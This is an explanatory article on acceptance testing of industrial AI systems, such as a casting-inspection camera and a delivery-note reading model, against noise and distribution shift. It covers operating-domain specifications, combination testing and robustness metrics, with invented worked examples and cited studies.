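# Acceptance testing of industrial AI systems against noisy and shifted inputs at the customer's site

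## Why an AI system that passed at the factory can fail at the site

An acceptance test is an agreed test that determines whether a customer takes over a system from its supplier. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), describes it in the entry *acceptance test* (2001) as a contractual test that proves to the customer that an item meets "certain conditions of its specification". Companies test pumps, switchgear and accounting software this way before they pay for them. They can do the same with machine-learning systems, such as a camera that sorts good parts from bad ones or a language model that reads incoming paperwork. The behaviour of these systems comes from example data.

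In *Acceptance Testing*, an overview from the engineers' association IEEE, the tester asks whether the delivered system does its job "under the conditions it will face in service". A pump that meets its specification will usually pass this test, because engineers know how to write pressure, temperature and fluid into a specification. A learned system can meet its specification and still fail in service. For example, the specification may promise that the system finds 98% of defects, but the customer's hall may have dimmer lamps than the room where the supplier measured that figure.

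### The factory test and the site test

Industry usually tests a system twice before accepting it, at the supplier's premises before delivery (the factory acceptance test) and at the customer's site after installation (the site acceptance test). The standard IEC 62381, *Automation systems in the process industry* (2024), contains requirements and checklists for both, and also covers integration tests, which check whether the subsystems work together. IEC wrote it because owners, buyers and vendors were spending a long time arguing over who had to test what.

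IEC defines the factory test as demonstrating that the system complies with its specification, and the site test as demonstrating that the *installation* of the system complies with the applicable standards, specifications and installation instructions. The checklists reflect this difference. At the factory, testers check start-up and restart, alarms, links to other systems and "other system functions". The site list is shorter and mostly covers inventory, mechanical inspection, wiring, switching on, and signals in and out.

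This makes sense for a conventional controller, because moving it doesn't change its logic. If it opened a valve at 80 degrees in the supplier's workshop, it will open the valve at 80 degrees in the plant, provided the wires run to the right terminals.

A foundry can borrow the IEC 62381 scheme only by analogy. IEC's "process industry" covers fields such as chemicals, water treatment, paper and cement, and excludes machine manufacturing. The standard's scope also excludes advanced process control, which includes model-based software. So a customer who writes "site acceptance test according to IEC 62381" into the contract for an AI camera has ordered a check of the installation. The two parties have to write their own test of whether the camera still finds a crack under the customer's lamps.

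### A camera that inspects castings

An invented example will make this concrete. A foundry buys a camera system to inspect metal castings. It produces 10,000 castings a day, of which 1% are defective. The system gives each image a score and rejects the casting if the score lies above a decision cut-off. Customer and supplier have agreed on two acceptance limits:

- The miss rate, which is the share of defective parts that the system passes as good, may be at most 2%.
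- The false-reject rate, which is the share of good parts that the system rejects, may be at most 3%.

A system that sits exactly on both limits would produce the following on an average day (all numbers invented).

| | System passes | System rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective castings | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| Good castings | 9,603 | 297 | 9,900 |
| Total | 9,605 | 395 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is 2 / 100, or 2%, and the false-reject rate is 297 / 9,900, or 3%. Because good castings outnumber defective ones 99 to 1, even a 3% false-reject rate means that three out of four castings in the reject bin are good. The contract does not mention overall accuracy because a system that passed every casting would be right 99% of the time, compared with 97% for this one.

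Published results also need to be broken down into misses and false rejects. *PatchFlow* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author at a casting plant of the carmaker Stellantis, reports a headline accuracy of about 96% for a detector that inspects photographs of valve bodies. The detector was trained on 78 good parts, then tested on 34 other good parts and 36 defective ones. It rejected none of the good parts and passed 3 of the defective ones, so its false-reject rate was 0% and its miss rate was 8.3%. The paper calls the 3 missed defects "false positives" because it counts "normal" as the positive result, but many engineers would call them "false negatives". The terms "miss" and "false reject" avoid this confusion, which matters when money depends on the number.

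A more serious limitation is that the 36 defects were nails that the researchers had laid on the valve bodies. Zhang and colleagues explain that real surface defects in die casting are blisters, peeling and pits, which come from contaminated metal, moisture in the mould or overheated metal. Detecting nails is a fair demonstration of the method but weak evidence that it would detect pits. A factory acceptance test can have the same weakness if it uses artificial defects in place of real ones.

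### Behaviour that comes from examples

A tester can read the rule that opens a valve at 80 degrees, but an AI system that inspects castings has no written rule for what a pore looks like. It learns this from training images. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) write that in machine learning the data "encode the requirements". If the supplier's training images included good castings with glare on them, the system probably tolerates glare. If they did not, neither the tester nor the supplier knows whether it does.

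Suppliers normally test their models on held-out data, which are images from the same collection as the training data but kept out of training. A good result supports claims only about further images from the same source. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed how weak a guide it can be to performance on other images. They trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random numbers that started the last stage of training. They compared the models on a standard test set of 3,712 cases and on 287 cases from a type of camera absent from the training data. The ten scores were further apart on the new camera, by more than the smaller sample would explain. Two of the models had nearly the same relation between predicted and actual risk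 on every familiar camera, but clearly different ones on the new camera.

D'Amour and colleagues found that models with practically the same factory result can behave differently at the site, and the factory result doesn't show which of them was delivered. This is worse for the purchaser than a general decline would be. If every model lost five points on a new camera, the customer could compensate by requiring five more points at the factory.

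The failure is also hard to notice. A miswired controller usually causes an obvious fault within the hour, but a camera system that sorts castings can make more errors while running at full speed, with no visible change on the line. *Trimming the Risk* (2024), a paper on learned inspection systems in factories, warns of "silent performance degradation" when production images differ from the training data, and names unexpected changes in light as one cause.

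### Noise and distribution shift

Noise is a disturbance of a single input that leaves the right answer unchanged, such as blur from a moving casting, a sensor error or a typing mistake in a text. The right answer depends on the condition of the casting itself, so if blur hides a crack completely, passing the casting is still a miss, even though no human could have found the crack in that image. A supplier may object, with some reason, that this is unfair. The supplier and customer can address this by agreeing beforehand how much blur the system must withstand, as part of the operating domain, the written description of the conditions under which the system should work.

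Distribution shift means that the inputs at the site differ from those the supplier used to build the system, occur in different proportions, or relate differently to the right answer. It cannot be detected from a single image. One dim photograph among thousands is noise, but if every photograph taken in a hall is dim, that is both noise and shift. In practice, the two differ in how they are tested. To test for noise, a tester can photograph the same casting twice, once cleanly and once with the disturbance, and compare the system's results. Testing for shift requires a whole collection of castings from the site.

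Let x be an image and y the right answer, "good" or "defective". The distribution p(x, y) describes how often each pairing of image and answer occurs. A shift is any difference between this distribution in the training data and at the site. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, sorts shifts into three kinds according to which part of the distribution changes.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | At the casting line |
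|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs ("covariate shift") | Which images occur | The right answer for any given image | The foundry switches to a lighter alloy |
| Changed proportions ("label shift") | The share of defective parts | How good parts look, and how defective parts look | A worn tool produces more defects |
| Changed link ("concept shift") | The right answer for some images | Often the images themselves | The customer tightens its definition of a defect |

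**Changed inputs.** With a lighter alloy, good castings come out brighter and pores stand out differently against the surface. The distribution of images, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label for a given image, p(y | x), stays the same. The system might reject good castings for their brightness, miss pores it used to catch, or still work well. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the simple example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. Factory examples are subtler. For aero-engine blades, *Robust Online Aero-Engine Blade Defect Detection via Dual-Alignment Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) lists differences in production lines, imaging conditions, blade position and the surface behind the defect.

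It is hard to predict even whether a new setting will raise or lower a system's scores. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Scenario Industrial Defect Detection via Domain-Robust Training and Metric-Aligned Selection*, tested a detector for industrial circuit boards on production scenarios absent from its training data. Its score for locating defects fell from 0.826 to 0.489, while its score for telling clean boards from defective ones rose from 0.543 to 0.696. This is one model in one competition, and Li, Wang and Wang decline to draw conclusions from the separate scores. Still, either score alone would have given a misleading picture of how the detector's performance changed.

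**Changed proportions.** Suppose the worn tool triples the share of defective castings from 1% to 3% (invented), and the defects look as they always did. Then p(y) has changed and p(x | y) has not, so both rates stay where they were. The system misses 6 of 300 defective castings and rejects 291 of 9,700 good ones, and it still meets both acceptance limits. But six bad castings a day now leave the hall where two did before. The reject bin changes too. With d for the share of defective castings, m for the miss rate and f for the false-reject rate, Bayes' theorem gives

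share of rejected castings that are defective = (1 − m) · d / [(1 − m) · d + f · (1 − d)]

which is 25% at d = 0.01 and 50% at d = 0.03. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes how to use the same theorem as a repair: if the customer knows the new share, the supplier can adjust the system's probabilities to it without building a new model.

In practice, a worn die may also leave new marks, which changes the inputs as well as the class proportions. The definitions of the types of shift can overlap too, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out, and *Shift Happens* has a fourth category, "other", for cases in which both p(x | y) and p(y | x) change.

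**Changed link.** Suppose the customer's quality department lowers the largest permissible pore from 0.8 to 0.5 millimetres (these figures are also invented). Nothing on the line looks different. Each day, 50 castings have a largest pore between the two sizes, and the system passes 48 of them, as its supplier intended. Under the new rule, the number of defective castings per day rises from 100 to 150. The system misses 50 of them, the 2 it missed before plus these 48, so the miss rate rises from 2% to 33%. Cleaning the lens will not help. Somebody has to label images by the new rule and at least reset the decision cut-off.

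The same mismatch can be present on the day of delivery, even if nothing has changed, when the supplier's staff labelled the training images by one rule of thumb and the customer's inspectors use another. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the articles that count as local news depend on where the newspaper is. What counts as a defect likewise depends on the site.

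Researchers tend to regard the changed link as the hardest case. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) explains that the usual repairs for the other shifts assume that part of the old relationship still holds, whereas here the relationship itself has changed. That ranking is right for someone building models, but it is nearly reversed for someone buying one. Both parties can read a new definition of a defect in a document, and they can calculate the effect of changed proportions from the formula above. But nobody can work out on paper how a lighter alloy will affect the system, which is the main reason to test at the site.

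*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* gives "conditional shift" as another name for a change in the link between inputs and their correct labels, whereas *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* uses it for a change in how each class looks. A contract is therefore safer if it names the specific change, such as "new alloy" or "new definition of a defect".

### Deliberate attack

Someone could also make the system fail on purpose, which an ordinary acceptance test does not cover. Noise and shift are not aimed at the system, so testing a fair sample of production shows roughly how often they cause errors. But an attacker searches for a single input that makes the system fail, and testing a thousand castings from the line would not show whether one exists.

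EU law also separates accidental faults from deliberate attacks. In the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (European Commission, *Article 15*), paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 covers unauthorised third parties and "adversarial examples", which are inputs designed to cause a mistake. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, classifies such attacks. IEC 62381 leaves security to a separate standard, and a customer who worries about sabotage should also order a security test.

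### A language model that reads delivery notes

Some of this changes when the output is text. In another invented example, a warehouse receives 400 paper delivery notes a day. Staff scan them, and a language model extracts the sender, order number, article numbers and quantities, which go directly into the stock system.

Noise here is a fold across a line, faint toner, a stamp on top of a digit, or a misspelt product name. The inputs change when staff start photographing notes with a phone, or when a new sender uses a layout that was not in the training data. The proportions of different kinds of notes change if handwritten ones, once rare, become common. The link between a page and its right answer changes if the customer decides that "quantity" should mean single pieces instead of cartons.

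The camera can miss a defect or reject a good part, and each error has its own rate, but text read from a document can be wrong in many more ways. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) includes cases in which one model dropped a single label and its 25% weight from a clean page but kept the entries around it, and others got numbers wrong. On a delivery note, an omission like that looks like a shorter delivery. Miss rate and false-reject rate therefore can't be applied unchanged to text, and the parties have to agree on what counts as an error.

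Document-parsing models can also perform worse at the site than at the factory. *Real5-OmniDocBench* (2026) warns that a model with an extremely high score on clean pages might fail badly on a receipt under a desk lamp or a page that curves into a book's spine. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* tested 58 models on the same 1,475 pages, including logistics documents, in three forms: clean images, images with simulated damage, and real photographs, copies and screenshots. TeleOCR came first on the clean pages with 87 points out of 100 but dropped to 69 on the real captures. Gemini 3.6 Flash was the best model on the real captures but only sixth on the clean pages, so a warehouse that chose its model on clean scans would have passed it over.

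## Which conditions the system must withstand

A warehouse that wants its language model to cope with phone photographs has to put this into the contract, and so does a foundry that wants its camera to cope with dim lamps. The place for such demands is the operating domain. An entry like "the camera must work in normal factory lighting" is nearly useless, because supplier and customer can both be honest about what is normal and still differ by a factor of three. A usable entry names an attribute, a range, a unit and a method of measurement, for example "light on the casting, 400 to 1,200 lux, by lux meter at the inspection point". (This figure is invented, like every other figure for the foundry below.)

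Some conditions, such as how greasy a casting is or how crumpled a delivery note is, have no convenient unit of measurement. The parties can define such conditions with samples that both sign, such as a set of photographs of dry and greasy castings or a folder of crumpled notes.

Each entry also needs a frequency, since the system's average result depends on how often it meets each condition. Rare conditions should still be tested. Suppose 1% of castings pass the camera in dim light, the miss rate is 50% there and 1% everywhere else, and defects are equally common in both. The overall miss rate is then 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 50%, or about 1.5%. That is within the agreed limit of 2%, although the system misses half the defects in dim light. *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer et al., 2021) notes that a test which weights all examples equally is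 least sensitive to failures in rare cases, and recommends separate test cases for the rare situations that matter. In an acceptance test, dim light would therefore be a separate condition with its own reported result.

### Operating domains in driving and aviation

The written domain comes from automated driving, where engineers call it the operational design domain. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO, 2023), sets out how to write one. It groups attributes into scenery such as roads and junctions, environmental conditions such as weather and light, and moving things such as traffic. A foundry would list different attributes, but it can use the same rules for setting boundaries. Under the standard, boundaries should be objective, so a vehicle that can handle only light rain needs an entry such as "less than 2.5 mm per hour". Attributes may depend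 on each other. For example, a vehicle may be allowed to drive at 70 km/h in the dry but only at 40 km/h in rain. A boundary can also include time, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain.

For a purchaser, the most useful idea in the standard is the "target operational domain", the real conditions at the place of use. The operational design domain describes what the vehicle can do, and either domain can be larger than the other. ISO mentions a city council that writes a target operational domain into its procurement specification. A foundry should likewise describe its own hall before it looks at the supplier's data sheet. If the light in the hall drops to 300 lux but the camera needs at least 400, both sides can see the gap from the documents and add a lamp. A customer who starts from the data sheet will probably not notice the gap until the hall gets darker in November.

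Aviation uses the same terms differently. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls the conditions for a whole system its "operational domain" and reserves "operational design domain" for the conditions of the AI component inside it. These definitions are in Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper* on machine learning; EASA (2026) opened a proposed Issue 03 for comment until August 2026. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that carmakers use "operational design domain" for the whole system. A contract that uses the term should therefore define it.

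The two levels are also useful on a casting line. The customer can measure belt speed, which affects the model by blurring the image. A casting moving at 0.6 metres per second travels 0.3 mm during a half-millisecond exposure, or three pixels if each pixel covers 0.1 mm (invented figures). EASA gives brightness, contrast and blur from vibration as examples of component attributes, and asks applicants to trace these attributes back to those of the system where they can. The contract should state belt speed because the customer can check it, but the supplier also needs the blur in pixels.

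*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts from the data and its parameters, whereas developers of road vehicles work from scenarios. Castings don't react to a camera the way other drivers react to a car, so a list of parameters suits the foundry better than a library of scenarios. Werner and colleagues put their parameters in a table and require it to include distributions as well as ranges.

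### Inside and outside the domain

The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 (ISO, 2025), which can still change, distinguishes between in-domain and out-of-domain robustness. In-domain robustness is how a neural network behaves under special conditions that can occur within its intended domain, including rare events. Out-of-domain robustness is how it behaves under conditions that typically occur outside that domain. The example is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background voices, a cheap microphone, a corrupted audio file and English technical terms that have become part of German all test its in-domain robustness. Austrian German, with its own words and pronunciation, is outside the domain. ISO explains that testing on Austrian German lets users know what to expect if they use the system in Austria, but doesn't imply that it was designed for use there.

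At the foundry, acceptance depends on in-domain results, while out-of-domain tests are run for information. If the domain's lower limit is 400 lux, a test at 300 lux shows whether performance declines gradually or drops sharply just below that limit. This helps the customer prepare for a lamp failure, but the supplier does not promise correct answers at 300 lux. A customer who wants that promise has to have the domain extended, and probably pay for it.

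It is safer for a contract to list the test conditions by name than to rely on the labels "in-domain" and "out-of-domain". ISO counts resistance to adversarial examples as in-domain robustness, so a contract that requires only "in-domain robustness according to ISO/IEC 24029-3" would include deliberate attacks, which the parties may not have meant. The draft standard also has a passage on distribution shift in its in-domain clause, although elsewhere it classifies data with a different distribution as out-of-domain.

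Outside the domain, the supplier may still have to meet other requirements, even if the system need not give correct answers. ISO accepts that a company may achieve robustness by organisational means, for instance by having the system detect a condition and hand over to an operator. The test then measures the detection. In its driving standard, ISO similarly recommends tests inside the domain, across its boundary and outside it, where the vehicle should, for example, not switch on.

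On the casting line, the camera could stop sorting below 400 lux and divert every casting to an inspector. It would then meet the contract in low light without inspecting anything. The system can also fail to detect low light or raise a false alarm in good light. False alarms on 1% of castings would give the inspector 100 extra castings a day (invented figures), so the contract also needs a limit on false alarms. Without one, a supplier could pass the test with a system that diverts every difficult casting to the inspector.

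If a simple sensor can detect a condition, using it is usually better than relying on the image. A light meter, for example, costs little and anyone can check it. No meter can identify an unfamiliar alloy, but the production order lists it. The system has to judge from the image alone only when neither a sensor nor the production order helps. This kind of detection is the hardest to test because the testers need examples of conditions that nobody anticipated.

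### Finding the disturbances

An ISO draft describes two ways of listing the conditions a system must withstand. Working top-down, engineers break the intended domain into parts, for instance a vehicle's surroundings into weather, light and road conditions. Working bottom-up, they start from disturbances and failures observed in use. The draft recommends working top-down at the beginning of a project, when there are no failures to collect yet.

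A checklist called CV-HAZOP helps with the top-down work. HAZOP stands for hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry in which engineers go through a plant part by part and ask what would happen if there were more of some quantity, less of it or none. CV-HAZOP does the same for computer vision. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, describe how it divides the process of seeing into light source, medium, object, observer and algorithm. At each place, the user picks a property and then a guide word for the way it changes. Defocus blur, for example, matches entry 1018, a change in the focus of the observer, which here is the camera. For the casting line, some of the questions could look like this (invented):

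| Place | Property | Guide word | What it could mean at the foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Brightness | Less | One of two lamps has failed |
| Medium | Clarity | Less | Steam drifts between camera and casting |
| Object | Reflection | More | Wet release agent shines like a flaw |
| Observer | Focus | Less | Vibration has loosened the lens |
| Algorithm | Numerical precision | Less | The model runs on a smaller processor than at the factory |

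The full checklist has 1,470 entries. Hu and colleagues needed disturbances that software can apply to a single picture, so they dropped the entries on the algorithm, the number of observers and changes over time, which left 954. A customer has no reason to drop those entries, because lamps age, a second camera may hang at a slightly different angle, and ISO warns in the draft that adapting a network to other hardware can affect its robustness.

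Hu and colleagues also reviewed 50 image distortions from two software collections. They judged 45 of them relevant to safety, and 31 of these had a continuous range of strengths. Many matched the same checklist entry, and keeping one distortion per entry left eight. A supplier who reports that its model withstands a standard set of image distortions has therefore covered only a small part of what can go wrong.

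No checklist covers the habits of a particular foundry. For example, workers may mark suspicious castings with chalk, and the camera may reject anything with chalk on it. People discover such habits by walking along the line, reading the maintenance log and asking the night shift. But a list compiled this way is also incomplete, because staff write down what stops the line and rarely notice what lets a defect through. EASA wants experts on both the surrounding system and the AI component to review the attributes, their ranges and their dependencies. At a foundry, the shift leader and the maintenance fitter would do this review with the supplier's developers.

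### A domain table for the casting line

After such a review, the foundry's operating domain might fit on one page (all numbers invented):

| Attribute and how to check it | Normal | Difficult, but inside the domain | Expected share of castings in the difficult range | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light on the casting (lux meter) | 800 to 1,200 lux | 400 to 799 lux | 10% | Sensor diverts castings to an inspector |
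| Belt speed (belt control) | Up to 0.4 m/s | Above 0.4 and up to 0.6 m/s, only at 800 lux or more | 15% | Belt control blocks the speed |
| Dirt on the lens (loss of contrast on a test plate) | Up to 5% | Above 5% and up to 15% | 10% | Alarm; customer cleans the lens |
| Rotation of the casting (angle gauge) | Up to 10° | Above 10° and up to 25° | 5% | System diverts the casting |
| Surface (reference photographs) | Dry | Thin film of release agent | 10% | System diverts the casting |
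| Alloy (production order) | Standard | Lighter alloy | 30% | Inspector checks by hand |
| Product (article number) | Valve bodies 1 to 4 | None | None | Inspector checks by hand |
| Mix of alloys (weekly production report) | 20% to 40% lighter alloy | None | None | Customer informs supplier |

A line under the table defines a defect and sets the largest permissible pore at 0.8 mm. The table includes the lighter alloy because the foundry already plans to introduce it, even if the supplier has never seen a casting made of it.

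The belt speed is restricted because the camera needs a longer exposure in dim light, say one millisecond instead of half a millisecond. At 0.6 metres per second, the casting would move 0.6 mm during that exposure, and the blur would be nearly as wide as the smallest pore that counts as a defect.

### Combinations

In this example, dim light doubles the blur and so does doubling the speed, so together they quadruple it. Testing each alone would not produce images this blurred. Combinations are also more common than they appear from the table. If the six difficult conditions occur independently, except that dim light and high speed never coincide, only 40% of castings reach the camera with none of them, and about 18%, or 1,800 a day, arrive with at least two at once. The draft therefore requires testing each disturbance by itself, where possible, and then testing what ISO calls "meaningful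 combinations".

Testing every combination of conditions takes a lot of work. Six attributes with two settings each give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, or 48 without those that join dim light to high speed. Aviation requires much stricter proof of coverage than a foundry usually will. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that EASA's guidelines demand proof that the domain has no critical gaps in its coverage.

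Pairwise combination testing, a method from software testing, makes sure that every *pair* of settings occurs at least once. Each run of the test contains one setting for each of the six attributes and therefore covers 15 pairs, which is why a few runs go a long way. Here six are enough:

| Run | Light | Belt | Lens | Position | Surface | Alloy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | Normal | Clean | Straight | Dry | Standard |
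| 2 | Dim | Normal | Dirty | Turned | Dry | Standard |
| 3 | Dim | Normal | Clean | Straight | Greasy | Lighter |
| 4 | Normal | Fast | Dirty | Straight | Greasy | Standard |
| 5 | Normal | Fast | Clean | Turned | Dry | Lighter |
| 6 | Normal | Normal | Dirty | Turned | Greasy | Lighter |

Every permitted pair of settings from any two columns appears in at least one row. For example, run 2 combines dim light with a dirty lens, and run 3 combines dim light with a greasy surface. No run combines all three, so the method would miss a failure that occurs only when all three are present. It assumes that most failures need no more than two conditions to coincide. This assumption is common in testing ordinary software but riskier for a learned system, where several small losses of contrast can add up until a pore disappears. If all three conditions regularly occur together on the night shift, the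 parties should add a seventh run by hand to cover them.

Another drawback of the short list is that a poor result in run 6 doesn't show which of its four difficulties caused it. Under the same assumption of independence, those four would coincide on about one casting a day. Also testing each difficulty alone makes the result easier to interpret and gives the foundry twelve test conditions: the normal one, six single difficulties and five combinations.

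### A dirty lens, a new product and a new mix

The supplier can reasonably call a dirty lens a maintenance problem, and the customer can reasonably reply that the supplier knew lenses get dirty in foundries. The table therefore sets a limit of 15% loss of contrast. Up to that limit, the supplier must deliver the agreed performance. Beyond it, the customer must clean the lens, and the supplier must provide an alarm that prompts someone to do so. This works only if the customer can keep the lens within the limit. If the lens reaches 15% after two hours and the staff clean it once per eight-hour shift, the camera spends six hours of every shift outside its domain. Before signing, the customer can hang a spare lens in the hall for a few days and measure how fast it gets dirty.

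If the foundry introduces a fifth valve body six months after signing, the contract's wording determines whether the part belongs to the domain. The ISO driving standard requires anyone who chooses a broad attribute to include everything listed beneath it. By the same logic, a contract for "aluminium valve bodies" covers the new part, while one for "valve bodies 1 to 4" does not. The supplier can hardly vouch for the system's performance on a part that nobody has designed yet, but a fixed list is of little use to a customer who introduces new products every few months. The two parties can keep the list and agree on a procedure for extending it, in which the supplier recalibrates the system, both repeat the test with the new part, and an inspector checks the new parts by hand in the meantime. They negotiate who pays for this, just as they negotiate who bears the risk of unforeseen inputs in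 general.

The warehouse runs into this problem much sooner, because a delivery note with an unknown layout may arrive every week. A list of known senders would be out of date within a month. The warehouse's domain therefore has to be broad, for example "printed notes in English or German, scanned at 200 dots per inch or more" (invented), and the test has to include notes from senders that the supplier has never seen.

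A change in the mix of inputs is the hardest case to spot, because every input still lies within its permitted range. ISO gives the example of a speech recogniser meant for equal numbers of men and women, whose performance can differ from the test result when 80% of the speakers are men. As an invented example, suppose the camera has a miss rate of 1% on the standard alloy and 4% on the lighter one, and both alloys have equally many defects per thousand castings. If 30% of the castings are made of the lighter alloy, the overall miss rate is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 4% = 1.9%, and the system passes. At 70%, the miss rate is 3.1%, but that mix is outside the domain given in the table, so the supplier is not in breach. A 40% share is within the domain, yet the miss rate is already 2.2%, which a test at the expected mix would not have revealed.

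The parties could test at the least favourable mix that the table permits, or they could apply the 2% limit to each alloy separately. If both alloys meet the limit, any mix of them does too. This camera would fail the stricter, per-alloy rule on the lighter alloy. That rule also takes more work to check, since the foundry has to find enough defective castings of both alloys.

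## How robustness is measured

Each of the foundry's twelve test conditions produces a miss rate and a false-reject rate, which makes 24 numbers. Researchers have proposed several ways to combine such numbers into a single robustness figure, and the same system can pass under one and fail under another. A contract therefore has to specify the metric as well as the acceptance limit.

### Performance drop

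The simplest metric is the performance drop:

performance drop = result under normal conditions − result under the test condition

Suppose the testers photograph 200 defective castings in normal light and again in dim light. (These figures are invented, as are all those for the foundry and the warehouse below.) The camera rejects 196 castings in normal light and 187 in dim light. Its detection rate, which is 100% minus the miss rate, falls by 4.5 percentage points, from 98% to 93.5%.

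Under the draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3, a system counts as robust if its drop in performance stays below a limit that the parties set before the test. On its own, this rule can favour the worse system. For example, if camera A detects 99% of defects in normal light and 96% in dim light, while camera B detects 95% in both, camera B has no drop but camera A finds more defects in either light. A supplier could also pass such a test by making the camera worse in normal light.

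Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, divide the two results instead of subtracting them:

ratio = result under the test condition / result under normal conditions

For the foundry's camera, the ratio of success rates is 93.5 / 98, or 0.95, where 1 means no loss. This ratio can make a large increase in errors look small. If detection falls from 99% to 98%, the ratio is 0.99, although the number of missed defects has doubled.

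A drop can also be compared with what the system had to lose. Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, subtract the score that guessing would earn:

relative drop = performance drop / (result under normal conditions − result of guessing)

This can be applied to the camera by averaging its detection rate and the share of good castings it passes. A machine that rejected castings at random would score 50%, however many it rejected. If the camera passes 97% of good castings in normal light and 95% in dim light, its average falls from 97.5% to 94.25%. It loses 3.25 of the 47.5 points by which it beat random rejection, or 6.8%.

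### A small drop from a poor start

Efe and Temizel tested detectors under changes in brightness and image size, on a scale where guessing earns 50. AnomalyCLIP, which needs no training pictures of the product it inspects, fell only 3.0 points from 57.3, but that was 41% of its advantage over guessing. PatchCore, an older and widely used detector, fell 9.7 points from 75.4, or 38% of its advantage.

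*RobustMAD* (Arunan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models that accept images and are small enough for a factory to run on its own computers, with roughly four billion parameters or fewer. It asked them 4,510 multiple-choice questions about 410 photographs of 20 kinds of product, then repeated the questions after adding motion blur to a random half of the photographs and darkening the other half. Accuracy over all questions fell by between 0.8 and 2.4 points, depending on the model.

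These averages include easy questions, such as what the object is called. On questions about defects in a single photograph, the results were lower and the drops varied more:

| Model | Original photographs | Blurred or dark | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 55.0% | 53.7% | 1.3 points |
| MiniCPM-V 4.0 | 76.2% | 75.7% | 0.5 points |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 76.6% | 72.9% | 3.7 points |

Under a contract that allowed a drop of at most two points, Phi-3.5-Vision would pass and Qwen3-VL-4B would fail, even though Qwen3-VL-4B scores 19 points higher on the bad photographs. None of the six models comes close to what a foundry needs, even on the good photographs. Arunan and colleagues combined blur and darkness into one result, so a customer whose only problem is dim light cannot tell how much of the drop would apply.

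The models also answered in their own words, and GPT-5 marked the answers from 1 to 5. Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 3.12 on the original photographs and 3.04 on the degraded ones. Human judges agreed with the marks in 93.8% of a sample. That is good enough for research, but a supplier whose payment depends on the result may reasonably object to another company's model as the judge.

### Paired tests

In the dim-light test, the camera saw the same 200 castings twice, so the testers can also count how often its verdict changed:

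| | Rejected in dim light | Passed in dim light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected in normal light | 184 | 12 | 196 |
| Passed in normal light | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 187 | 13 | 200 |

The verdict changed for 12 + 3 = 15 of the 200 castings, or 7.5%. The performance drop is smaller, (12 − 3) / 200 = 4.5%, because the three defects that the camera found only in dim light offset three of the 12 it no longer found. ISO/IEC uses "stability" for the ability to keep the same output under a specified disturbance. The share of changed verdicts measures how far a system falls short of full stability.

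Testers do not need to know which castings are defective, because such a test compares the camera's results only with each other. The foundry could run a whole shift's production past the camera twice and learn a good deal about how consistent its results are before an inspector labels any castings.

But a stable system can be wrong every time. A camera that passes everything always gives the same result, and the one casting in the table that was wrongly passed in both lights also counts as stable. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about 3,000 artificial bank cheques, all dated 2024, and then gave it 400 cheques from another source. It read the date on every one of the 400 as "06/05/2024". A stability test on these cheques would have given the date field a perfect score.

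Stability is therefore an additional requirement. A high share of changed verdicts is a reason to reject the system or investigate further, but a low share is little evidence that the system works until somebody has checked the answers.

### One number for several conditions

Corso and colleagues compared more than 500 image classifiers on three tasks, such as recognising animals in photographs from wildlife cameras. They averaged the ratio over three shifts. They preferred the average to the worst case because they wanted the top-scoring models to do well on all three shifts. But an average doesn't ensure this. A camera with ratios of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.55 averages 0.85 and ranks above one with 0.84 on all three, although it loses almost half its detections under the third shift.

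The worst result avoids this:

worst result = lowest result over all test conditions

Judging a camera by its lowest score can make it look worse than it is. Even if the camera is equally good in all twelve conditions, chance will make one of the twelve measurements the lowest, and that measurement will understate its performance. The problem grows as the parties test more conditions, and the remedy is a larger sample for each.

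Mean corruption error is an older summary that still turns up in suppliers' documents. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced it in 2019 with a collection of artificially damaged photographs, which contains 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and sensor noise, at five severities each. For each kind of damage c, one adds up the system's error rates over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a neural network from 2012:

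corruption error(c) = sum of the system's five error rates / sum of AlexNet's five error rates

mean corruption error = average of corruption error(c) over the 15 kinds of damage

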